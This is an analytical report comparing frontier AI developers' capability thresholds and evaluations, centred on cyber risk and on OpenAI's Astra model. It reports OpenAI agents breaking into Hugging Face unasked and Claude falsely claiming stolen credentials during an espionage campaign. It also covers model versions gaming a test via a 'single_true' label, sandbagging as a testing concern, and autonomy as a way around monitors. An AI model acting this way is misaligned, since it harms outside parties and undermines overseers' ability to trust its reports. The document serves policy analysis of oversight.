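A model that reached only CB-2 would trigger neither promise. The promises also leave out a wide range of cases between the two situations they cover. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are three months behind, one with excellent safeguards and the other with poor ones. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. This may well be the usual situation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

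Press reports tended to describe the change more simply. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, for example, said that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's essay on if-then commitments, advocated the changes. He now considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers goals that a company aspires to.

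Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, and it did so in November. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the six-week delay was voluntary and not a response to any incident. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry should slow down.

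These delays weaken the claim that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business after dropping its old promise. But they don't replace that promise, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself in January whether its safety work has progressed enough. Amodei now wants governments to stop all developers from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is roughly the restriction Anthropic had once promised to follow on its own.

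### Google DeepMind: harm instead of skill

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so besides assessing the model's skills, assessors have to estimate how many attackers would use it, what they would attack and how well defenders would cope.

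The company's first version, from May 2024, was more concrete. It had one level for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, and another for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. OpenAI's High level may miss these automated attacks, while the company's 2025 wording covers them if they add up to severe harm. The newer wording seems to describe better what makes them dangerous, but it is much harder to test whether a model meets it.

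Google DeepMind deals with some of that difficulty by setting alert thresholds below the critical levels. These are results on early-warning tests, chosen so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches the critical level. After an alert, the company prepares a response and examines the model more closely. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. If a model does reach a critical level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body reviews it before general release.

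The 2025 framework also has a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind added it five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. For AI research, the framework has one level for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

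### Meta and the word "uniquely"

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to each one, and assesses how much a model would contribute to those scenarios. One of its cyber outcomes is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network protected to the best current standards, with up-to-date software and multi-factor logins. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.

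Meta rates a model's risk as "critical" if the model would "uniquely enable" at least one such scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned release. Meta would then stop development. The risk is "high" if the model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out, and Meta would not release such a model. Below that, the risk is moderate and Meta may release the model. Meta's levels have almost the same names as OpenAI's, but Meta's take safeguards into account. OpenAI would keep a Critical model at that level whatever its safeguards, while Meta could lower the same model's risk to moderate if the safeguards worked.

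The word "uniquely" makes the level depend on what else is available. If an attacker could do the same thing with a rival's model or ordinary hacking tools, Meta's model would not be the unique cause. In April 2026, Meta published a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with a broader list of risks.

### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a Chinese framework

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took an unusual approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 by setting numerical limits on behaviour. Grok had to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions in xAI's tests, and it had to be dishonest in less than half of the cases on a public test of lying under pressure. Anyone with the test can check such a limit. But it measures refusals and honesty, and a very dangerous model that refuses well would pass.

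Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, tracks weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and rates each from low to critical. The cyber category covers significant help to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.

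Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in the same month and was the most specific about the attacker. A model reaches its cyber threshold if it enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The help must go beyond what other public research or tools provide. Amazon will not deploy a model above the threshold without appropriate safeguards.

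In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing, published a framework with yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. Under the framework, developers should apply stronger safeguards and a controlled release to a model in the yellow zone, and suspend development, deployment or both for one in the red zone. Assessors consider the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the threat possible, so the same model can be yellow in one setting and red in another.

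### The cyber thresholds side by side

| Developer and date of text | Who acts | Task | Target | Compared with what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Mainly the model | Automate whole operations, or find and exploit relevant flaws | "Reasonably hardened" for operations | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | The model alone, or with only a goal from a person | Build zero-day exploits, or carry out novel attacks | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Not stated | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
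| Anthropic (2026) | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | Case-by-case decision |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | An attacker with the model's help | High-impact attacks | Not stated | Expected harm without the model | Safety case before release |
| Meta, critical (2025) | Mainly the model, in the outcomes described here | Compromise a network, or exploit zero-days | Best-practice security | Other available means ("uniquely") | Stop development |
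| Microsoft (2025) | An attacker with the model's help | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure | The attacker without the model | Reduce the risk, or pause |
| Amazon (2025) | Moderately skilled person | Find new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not stated | Other public research and tools | No deployment without safeguards |
| xAI (2025) | Anyone who asks | Get answers to restricted questions | – | A fixed rate of answers | No deployment above the limit |
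| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Depends on the threat source | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the setting | Yellow and red lines | Controlled release, or suspension |

### One invented model under every framework

A hypothetical model can break into the network of a well-defended company and copy its customer records. The company installs updates quickly, requires two-step logins and has a competent security team. The model carries out most of each attack itself, but gets stuck about twice and needs an experienced person to suggest what to try next. It uses stolen passwords and badly configured servers, and has never found a zero-day.

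OpenAI would probably rate the model High. It is debatable whether the model has automated the operation "end-to-end", because it occasionally needs help, but it removes most of the labour that limits such attacks. It would not be rated Critical, because it needs that help and uses familiar methods.

At Anthropic it would cross no threshold. The company might restrict the model anyway, as it did with Mythos Preview.

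Google DeepMind's early-warning tests would very likely raise an alert. Whether the model had reached the critical level would depend on an estimate of the added harm. That harm might be small if only a few hundred people in the world could give the model the right hint at the right moment and most of them had good jobs in security, but it could be severe if any moderately skilled criminal could do it.

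Meta's outcome matches the target almost exactly, but it requires the compromise to be automated. Because the model needed two hints per attack, Meta would probably rate it high and not release it. If Meta judged the hints trivial, and no other tool could do the same, it could rate the model critical and would then have to stop developing it.

Amazon's threshold would not apply, since the model discovers no new vulnerabilities, though the victim would lose the same records if the vulnerabilities were new. Microsoft's would depend on whether the attacks were highly disruptive or destructive. Copying records might be neither, although the same access would let an attacker shut the company down. xAI's limits would depend on how often the model refused, so a version trained to refuse reliably would pass even though it had the same capabilities. Under the Chinese framework, the model would probably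 be rated yellow if the developer released it only to vetted security firms, and might be rated red if anyone could download it.

### Why the lines differ

Developers disagree partly because they have different threat models, or accounts of how harm would come about. Amazon's threshold makes sense if attackers are held back by a shortage of people who can find new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's High level makes sense if they are held back by a shortage of labour, in which case a model that does routine hacking cheaply is dangerous even if it finds no new vulnerabilities. Both accounts are plausible, and real attackers use both new vulnerabilities and routine methods. A developer that chose only one account would miss models that are dangerous in the other way.

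How a company releases its models also affects how it draws these lines. A developer that keeps the weights private can monitor users, refuse requests and withdraw access when something goes wrong, but one that publishes them can do none of this for copies already downloaded. Meta wrote its 2025 framework when it was publishing the weights of its Llama models, so its main decision was whether to release a model at all. That decision naturally raises the question of what a release would add to the tools already publicly available.

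But the answer to that question depends on what other developers have published. Suppose a rival publishes a model that can compromise well-defended networks. Meta's next model with the same ability would no longer "uniquely" enable the attack, and Amazon's would no longer help beyond what public tools provide. Both thresholds would become harder to reach, although neither company's model had become any safer. OpenAI's biology threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 would not change, because their baselines are fixed at 2021 and 2023 respectively.

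The moving baseline has a decent argument behind it, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have an equivalent. It works less well when several companies use it at once, because each can truthfully point to the others' models, and the total danger grows while no single release crosses a line. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies heavily on the comparison with other developers to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report.

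### What comparative studies found

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It sorted extracts from each policy by subject, such as capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the conditions for halting development, and found that the policies share much of their basic structure. This method shows clearly what companies have written, but METR didn't grade the policies.

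*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, to specify capability thresholds for pausing development, or to search systematically for unidentified risks.

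These scores are based on published documents, so they don't show whether a company does careful work in private or keeps its public promises. The criteria also favour industries where engineers can calculate a tolerable risk from decades of accident data. The lack of such data is a weaker excuse for the missing pause thresholds, because a company doesn't need it to write down when it would stop. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

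## What do the definitions assume about tools, access and human direction?

Whether a model can break into a hardened system depends on its training, the software around it, how much computing it may use, what information it has about the target and how much a person helps. OpenAI's definitions mention some of these conditions and its testing rules settle others, but several have no stated value. Two careful testers could therefore make different choices and place the same model at different levels.

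### Tools

Of the four conditions in OpenAI's cyber thresholds, only the exploit route to Critical mentions tools, by referring to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI dropped that term when it restated the definition in August 2026, and the term is also missing from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. OpenAI kept the idea in its simpler description of 1 September, writing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, also described Astra to reporters that day, but the sentence that appeared in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* did not include that qualification.

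Dropping the term probably didn't change the tests, because a model without tools can't run an exploit to check that it works. But the change makes it less clear what has reached the threshold. Suppose someone pastes part of a browser's code into a chat window and asks for a flaw. The model suggests several but can't test them, and most are wrong. The same weights, run as an agent with a debugger, a working copy of the browser and a day of repeated attempts, might produce a working exploit. In that case, if the threshold applies to the model and its scaffold together, the agent reaches it and the chat product doesn't. If it applies to the weights, both products reach it, because the weights are judged by what they can do with the best scaffold.

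OpenAI mostly assigns the level to the model, after testing it with the best scaffolds it has. But OpenAI also says in its framework that a significant new feature, or a new agent built for use inside the company, can require a fresh assessment, which implies that the level depends on more than the model's weights.

Assigning the level to the weights is safer if someone steals them, since a thief can use any scaffold. But a model's level can become wrong without any change to the model. If OpenAI rates a model High in January and a programmer publishes a much better scaffold in March, the model may then meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI commits to watching for such improvements and updating its tests as needed, but it sets no schedule.

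OpenAI also treats limits on tools as a safeguard. It may argue that a capable model can be released because the system's design and permissions leave the model no way to carry out harm. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools. So the company gives a model every useful tool when measuring capability and may remove some to reduce risk. This is consistent, but a reader can't tell from a Critical rating which tools come with the model when it is sold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to change its framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

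### Access

"Access" in the September description could mean what the model can reach, such as a target's source code or the internet, or how much of the model's ability OpenAI lets a user have.

The second kind of access greatly changes what users see. OpenAI gave Astra a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits. Astra completed 2.4% of them under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run against their own organisations, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. An outsider who tested only the ordinary product would have concluded that Astra was bad at both kinds of task.

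OpenAI's own testers avoid that mistake by using a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings. They try to approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get from it.

This leaves open how much the attacker can spend and what he already has. OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, but it publishes no budget for either. A criminal gang with $20,000 and an intelligence agency with a data centre would get different results from the same weights.

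In its main expert-led tests of Astra, OpenAI gave the model the source code of the browser and the operating system it was to attack. Attackers can download the source code of many widely used programs, but the makers of others keep theirs secret. A model that needs the source code might threaten most web browsers but have little effect on the control software of a power station. OpenAI separately tested whether models could work out how 262 compiled programs functioned without seeing their source code, but reverse engineering a program is only part of attacking it.

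In the same expert-led tests, Astra could search the web and split its work among up to 64 subagents, copies of a model that handle parts of a task at the same time. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra without access to the public internet, so its results and OpenAI's come from different conditions. The definitions refer to what "a model" can do and don't say how many copies may work together. OpenAI was right to allow many, since attackers will use many too. But the limit of 64 was presumably set by the software or the budget, and nobody has shown that adding more subagents would make no difference.

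Further training can also change whether a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow task) if the company plans to release its weights. When OpenAI itself derives a model from one below High, the framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. That is sensible for a smaller, cheaper copy, but riskier for a version trained on thousands of hacking exercises to increase the relevant capability. OpenAI would have to notice that the exception applied to that version.

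### How computing budgets change results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the clearest evidence that these conditions matter. Its findings concern how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write. With more tokens, a model can reason for longer, try more approaches and recover from more mistakes.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, testers limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare models released at different times. AISI estimated that six of the tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Testing only under the limit would therefore have understated what the model could do.

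The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the token budget exceeded 10 million, and that some tasks took 50 million. AISI's earlier study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

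AISI points out that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Those are the tasks that matter most for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns whole attacks and exploits for hardened systems. A test with too small a budget can therefore badly underestimate dangerous abilities even if it measures minor ones quite accurately.

A definition that assumed an unlimited budget would include a model that needs $50 million of computing to produce each working exploit, even though few criminals could afford that and a government could hire a team of experts for less. The definition could instead name a sum that the attacker in question could plausibly spend. That sum would need regular review, because computing gets cheaper and newer models tend to need fewer tokens for the same work.

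### A 32-step attack without defenders

AISI's most realistic tests are its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving near that limit. According to AISI, no model had finished the range with less than 30 million tokens.

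AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development), and it completed the attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer checkpoint was also the first to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore covered two versions with noticeably different abilities, and a capability rating based on the first would have been out of date for the second.

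The range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, the defensive software that companies often have is missing, and setting off alarms has no consequences. Because the model can try again after each failure, a success rate of three in ten on the range may not carry over to a well-run company, where the first failure might alert the security team and end the attack.

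AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Completing the range therefore wouldn't show that a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for operations, which requires "reasonably hardened" targets, let alone the Critical one. Completing it is evidence that the model can persist with a long plan without human correction.

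### A scale of human direction

The definitions also differ in how much they expect a person to do. There are roughly four possibilities:

- Advice: a person asks questions and does the work.
- Guided work: the model carries out steps, while a person chooses what to try next or rescues it from dead ends.
- Delegated work: a person sets a goal and the model does everything needed to reach it.
- Unrequested action: the model does something harmful that nobody asked for.

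| Phrase | Where it appears | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Biology and chemistry, High | Advice or guided work |
| "enable an expert" | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Advice or guided work |
| "automating" | Cybersecurity, High | Delegated work, perhaps with occasional guidance |
| "without human intervention" | Cybersecurity, Critical, and one route to Critical in biology | Delegated work |
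| "given only a high level desired goal" | Cybersecurity, Critical | Delegated work |
| "research engineer assistant" | AI self-improvement, High | Guided or delegated work |
| "fully automated AI R&D" | AI self-improvement, Critical | Delegated work |
| "without a person guiding each step" | OpenAI's description of Critical, September 2026 | Guided or delegated work |
| "without being directed by a human" | Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category | Delegated work or unrequested action |

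A model can reach High in biology by advising people, but in cybersecurity it has to do most of the work itself even at High. The two cybersecurity levels therefore require similar degrees of autonomy and differ mainly in the difficulty of the target and the novelty of the attack.

Zach Stein-Perlman objected to this in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated anything, and that a threshold worded around "automating" could miss this. If a model made each of a thousand skilled criminals ten times as productive, the effect might resemble that of ten thousand criminals, although a person would still be steering every attack. OpenAI could answer that such a model "removes existing bottlenecks", and that automation is only one example of how a model might do so. It could also argue that the number of people able to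 guide attacks limits how far they can grow. That is true, but more people could guide them if the model also reduced the skill required. OpenAI's own blog post of December 2025 counted meaningful help with complex intrusions as High, so the company seems to have recognized the problem, though it hasn't changed the framework's wording.

No threshold in the table requires a model to act without being asked, because that is mainly a matter of propensity. OpenAI addresses such actions in its safeguards. Its threat model for Astra includes harmful cyber actions that the model starts without an authorised request, such as evading security controls or attacking an outside party's live system. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that requested and unrequested actions can be hard to separate. OpenAI had told its agents to develop exploits in a test, but nobody had asked them to attack another company.

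### "Without human intervention" and "without a person guiding each step"

OpenAI's formal definition of Critical requires a model to build exploits "without human intervention". The September description requires only that it does so "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, a model that a person guides through nine steps out of ten would meet the second condition but not the first.

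OpenAI surely meant something stricter than that. But a model might work on a browser for forty hours and get stuck three times, and each time an expert might spend five minutes suggesting a different part of the program to examine. Most people would say that the model worked without a person guiding each step, so it fits the public description. It doesn't meet the formal definition, which matters because the expert's help may have included the one thing that an ordinary criminal couldn't supply.

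OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra came closer to the formal definition. OpenAI notes that in most research of this kind, a person points the agent at a promising part of the program, contributes ideas and steers it away from dead ends. In these tests, the experts gave Astra a goal, supervised it for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to share knowledge or influence the direction of its research.

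After Astra first compromised the browser, the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, and it did. It seems too strict to count any further instruction as intervention, which would mean that the test no longer met the definition, although an ordinary attacker would have had no experts to point out the mismatch.

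People can also give guidance in advance. A scaffold might contain an expert's checklist of the stages of an attack, along with rules for when to abandon an approach. Even if nobody intervenes once the model starts, much of its direction came from a person. OpenAI's practice of testing with the best scaffolds makes sense for measuring danger, because an attacker can copy a checklist, but it makes "without human intervention" a weaker claim about the model's independence than it appears. California's statute raises a related difficulty, because applying it requires judging whether human oversight was "meaningful".

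### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people had to step in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

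The operators chose the targets and built the scaffold. They also approved the main escalations, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it, and decided which stolen data to keep. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. On the scale above, the individual tasks were delegated, but the campaign as a whole was guided.

The campaign would easily fit the phrase "without a person guiding each step", but not "without human intervention". It would also not reach the Critical threshold by the operation route, because the operators supplied much more than a goal. Whether it fits "automating end-to-end cyber operations", the phrase in the High threshold, depends on how much weight one gives the approvals.

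The percentage doesn't settle this, because it measures how much people did, not why. If the operators were only giving permission, they could have told Claude to proceed without asking, and the human share would have fallen to almost nothing even though the model was no more capable. If they were supplying judgement that Claude lacked, the campaign would have failed without them. Anthropic's account gives some evidence that Claude needed their judgement. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its results. To find out how much a model depends on people, a tester would have to remove them and see what still succeeds.

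### Long-range Autonomy

OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as a model's ability to work alone for long enough to carry out a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes tricking people when the plan requires it, which the cyber thresholds don't mention.

Long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so it has no High or Critical level of its own. OpenAI gives two reasons for putting an ability in this category: researchers may not yet be able to measure it rigorously, or it may cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Both seem to apply here. A model that can work alone for a month does no harm by planning a trip, but the same ability would give a model skilled at hacking much more time to find a way around its monitors.

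Under its framework, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked area. One argument OpenAI can make in the report is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. It could hardly argue this for a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity by working without human intervention.

The case for leaving autonomy without thresholds has weakened since April 2025, because researchers have become better at measuring it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But the longest task in that set takes a person 12 hours, and the newest models succeed so often on the longest tasks that AISI can no longer estimate precisely how long a task they can complete. Testing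 whether a model can deceive real employees over several weeks would be harder still, and ethically awkward. For now, a model could go from working alone for a day to working alone for a month without crossing any threshold, if its other abilities stayed the same.

### Baselines that stand still

OpenAI's fixed baselines, 2021 for biology and 2024 for self-improvement, become harder to use as they age. A fair biology test would compare people who have the model with people who have search engines, textbooks and the software of 2021, but no modern chatbot. Search engines now include AI answers, so researchers have to block those features for the control group. Some participants will also have learned their biology from a chatbot, and researchers can't remove that knowledge. The 2024 baseline refers to a particular group of people at OpenAI. As they leave and others join who have never worked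 there without strong AI tools, the company has to estimate how productive its staff would be under 2024 conditions, which fewer of them will have experienced.

Once all leading models give a novice much more help than the tools of 2021 did, they will all cross the threshold, and it will also no longer distinguish a small improvement from a large one. OpenAI would then have to use the Critical threshold to tell these models apart, or add a level between the two.

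The cyber thresholds have no baseline year and would be clearer with one. The High threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks", which could be read to exclude any bottleneck that an earlier model has already removed. OpenAI evidently doesn't read the phrase that way, since it has treated a succession of models as High since February 2026.

The Critical threshold depends on targets being "hardened", and what counts as hardened changes as defences improve. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. If defenders do this across enough software, a model that can exploit many hardened systems today may be able to exploit only a few in two years, and it would then fall below Critical even though its capabilities had not changed.

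## How does a developer decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

OpenAI assigns a capability level in a process that starts with automated tests and ends with a decision by its chief executive. A poor score on the tests can be nearly enough to determine the level. Astra scored very well, so OpenAI's experts had to judge whether a few impressive attacks showed that it could attack "many" hardened systems.

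### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first decides whether its Preparedness Framework covers a model. The framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses that threshold's risks. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

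Staff then run automated tests that they can easily repeat for each release, and compare each score with the test's indicative threshold. They record the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, such as a known fault in a test.

The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". This might involve experts attacking real software with the model's help, laboratory studies with volunteers, or tests by an outside organisation. If no score passed its indicative threshold, the group may decide without a deep dive. A model that does badly on the cheaper initial tests may therefore never be tested further, which is efficient if those tests are reliable but otherwise risks missing a capability that crosses the threshold.

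If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose a different release, perhaps to fewer customers. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a chosen delegate, who makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

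The framework also has a fast track for urgent risks. OpenAI moved at about that speed in August 2026, when it issued a public warning within days of getting new test results for Astra.

### What high and low scores show

OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall (the share of dangerous models that a test flags) and high precision (the share of flagged models that are dangerous). High recall is much easier to achieve, because a developer can test for a skill that the dangerous task requires.

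Suppose that 10 out of 100 models could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. All 10 can answer hard questions about failed laboratory experiments, because nobody could give that guidance without knowing the answers. Another 40 models can answer the questions too, but can't coach a beginner through months of practical work. If a developer uses these questions as a test, it can rule out the danger for the 50 models that fail, but a model that passes has only a one in five chance of being dangerous, because 10 of the 50 that pass are.

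For example, OpenAI ran four biology tests on Astra for the High level. All four were on laboratory problems, because OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main things that novices lack. It reported each score with and without an adjustment that counts every refusal as correct, on the assumption that the model might have known the answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
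|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

In three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold near the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra passed three thresholds, but it passed the 80% threshold only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. The adjusted score is therefore an upper limit, which a tester needs to rule out an ability, but it would be poor evidence that Astra has the ability. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning that capable models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them.

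A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that the answer was always one, because a label in the test software contained the phrase "single_true".

A low score rules out an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit it and the model neither refused nor deliberately underperformed.

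OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was not Critical in biology. In one test, Astra had to rank 1,100 variants of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy by how well they would assemble. A perfect ranking would score 1, and Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.600. It also scored below the thresholds on three new tests that use unpublished laboratory data. The conclusion depends on these thresholds, which OpenAI says were difficult to set. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, calls its approach preliminary, and expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

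### Treating a model as High without proof

A developer can apply the stricter safeguards when tests can no longer rule out an ability, even though nobody has shown that the model has it. This is precautionary classification, and the largest developers first put their thresholds into effect this way.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and against use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had this capability, and it could still rule out the need for the next level of protection.

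In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching its High capability threshold in biology. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Tests showed that the agent had relevant knowledge, but no experiment had shown novices succeeding at the real task.

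In December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first that it treated that way. OpenAI had not shown that the model could automate whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets, but it couldn't rule this out. Even without proof, the classification should have led to safeguards, and a watchdog later filed a legal complaint about them.

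Precaution makes sense when the safeguards are ready and their burden is small compared with the possible harm. It also spares the company a long argument about whether the evidence is good enough. But outsiders learn less from a "High" classification, because it can mean either that a model has the ability or that OpenAI doesn't know. A company that has already applied the safeguards also has less reason to find out. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still placed Astra at High in biology only as a precaution, and it said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

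Treating a model as Critical out of caution burdens a developer far more than treating it as High. A company can sell a High model once the safeguards are in place, but it has to restrict its own research on a Critical one. Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to decide whether to take that precaution.

### Astra, from August to September

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra, which it published the next day: it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It based this on new internal test results and expert opinions. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted Astra's tools, moved testing of its more capable models into isolated environments and strengthened the encryption of their weights.

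A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models over cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, but that limited who could use a finished model, whereas OpenAI was interrupting development.

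OpenAI had already begun pausing other work for a different reason. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, it reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. It gave safety research priority in the move.

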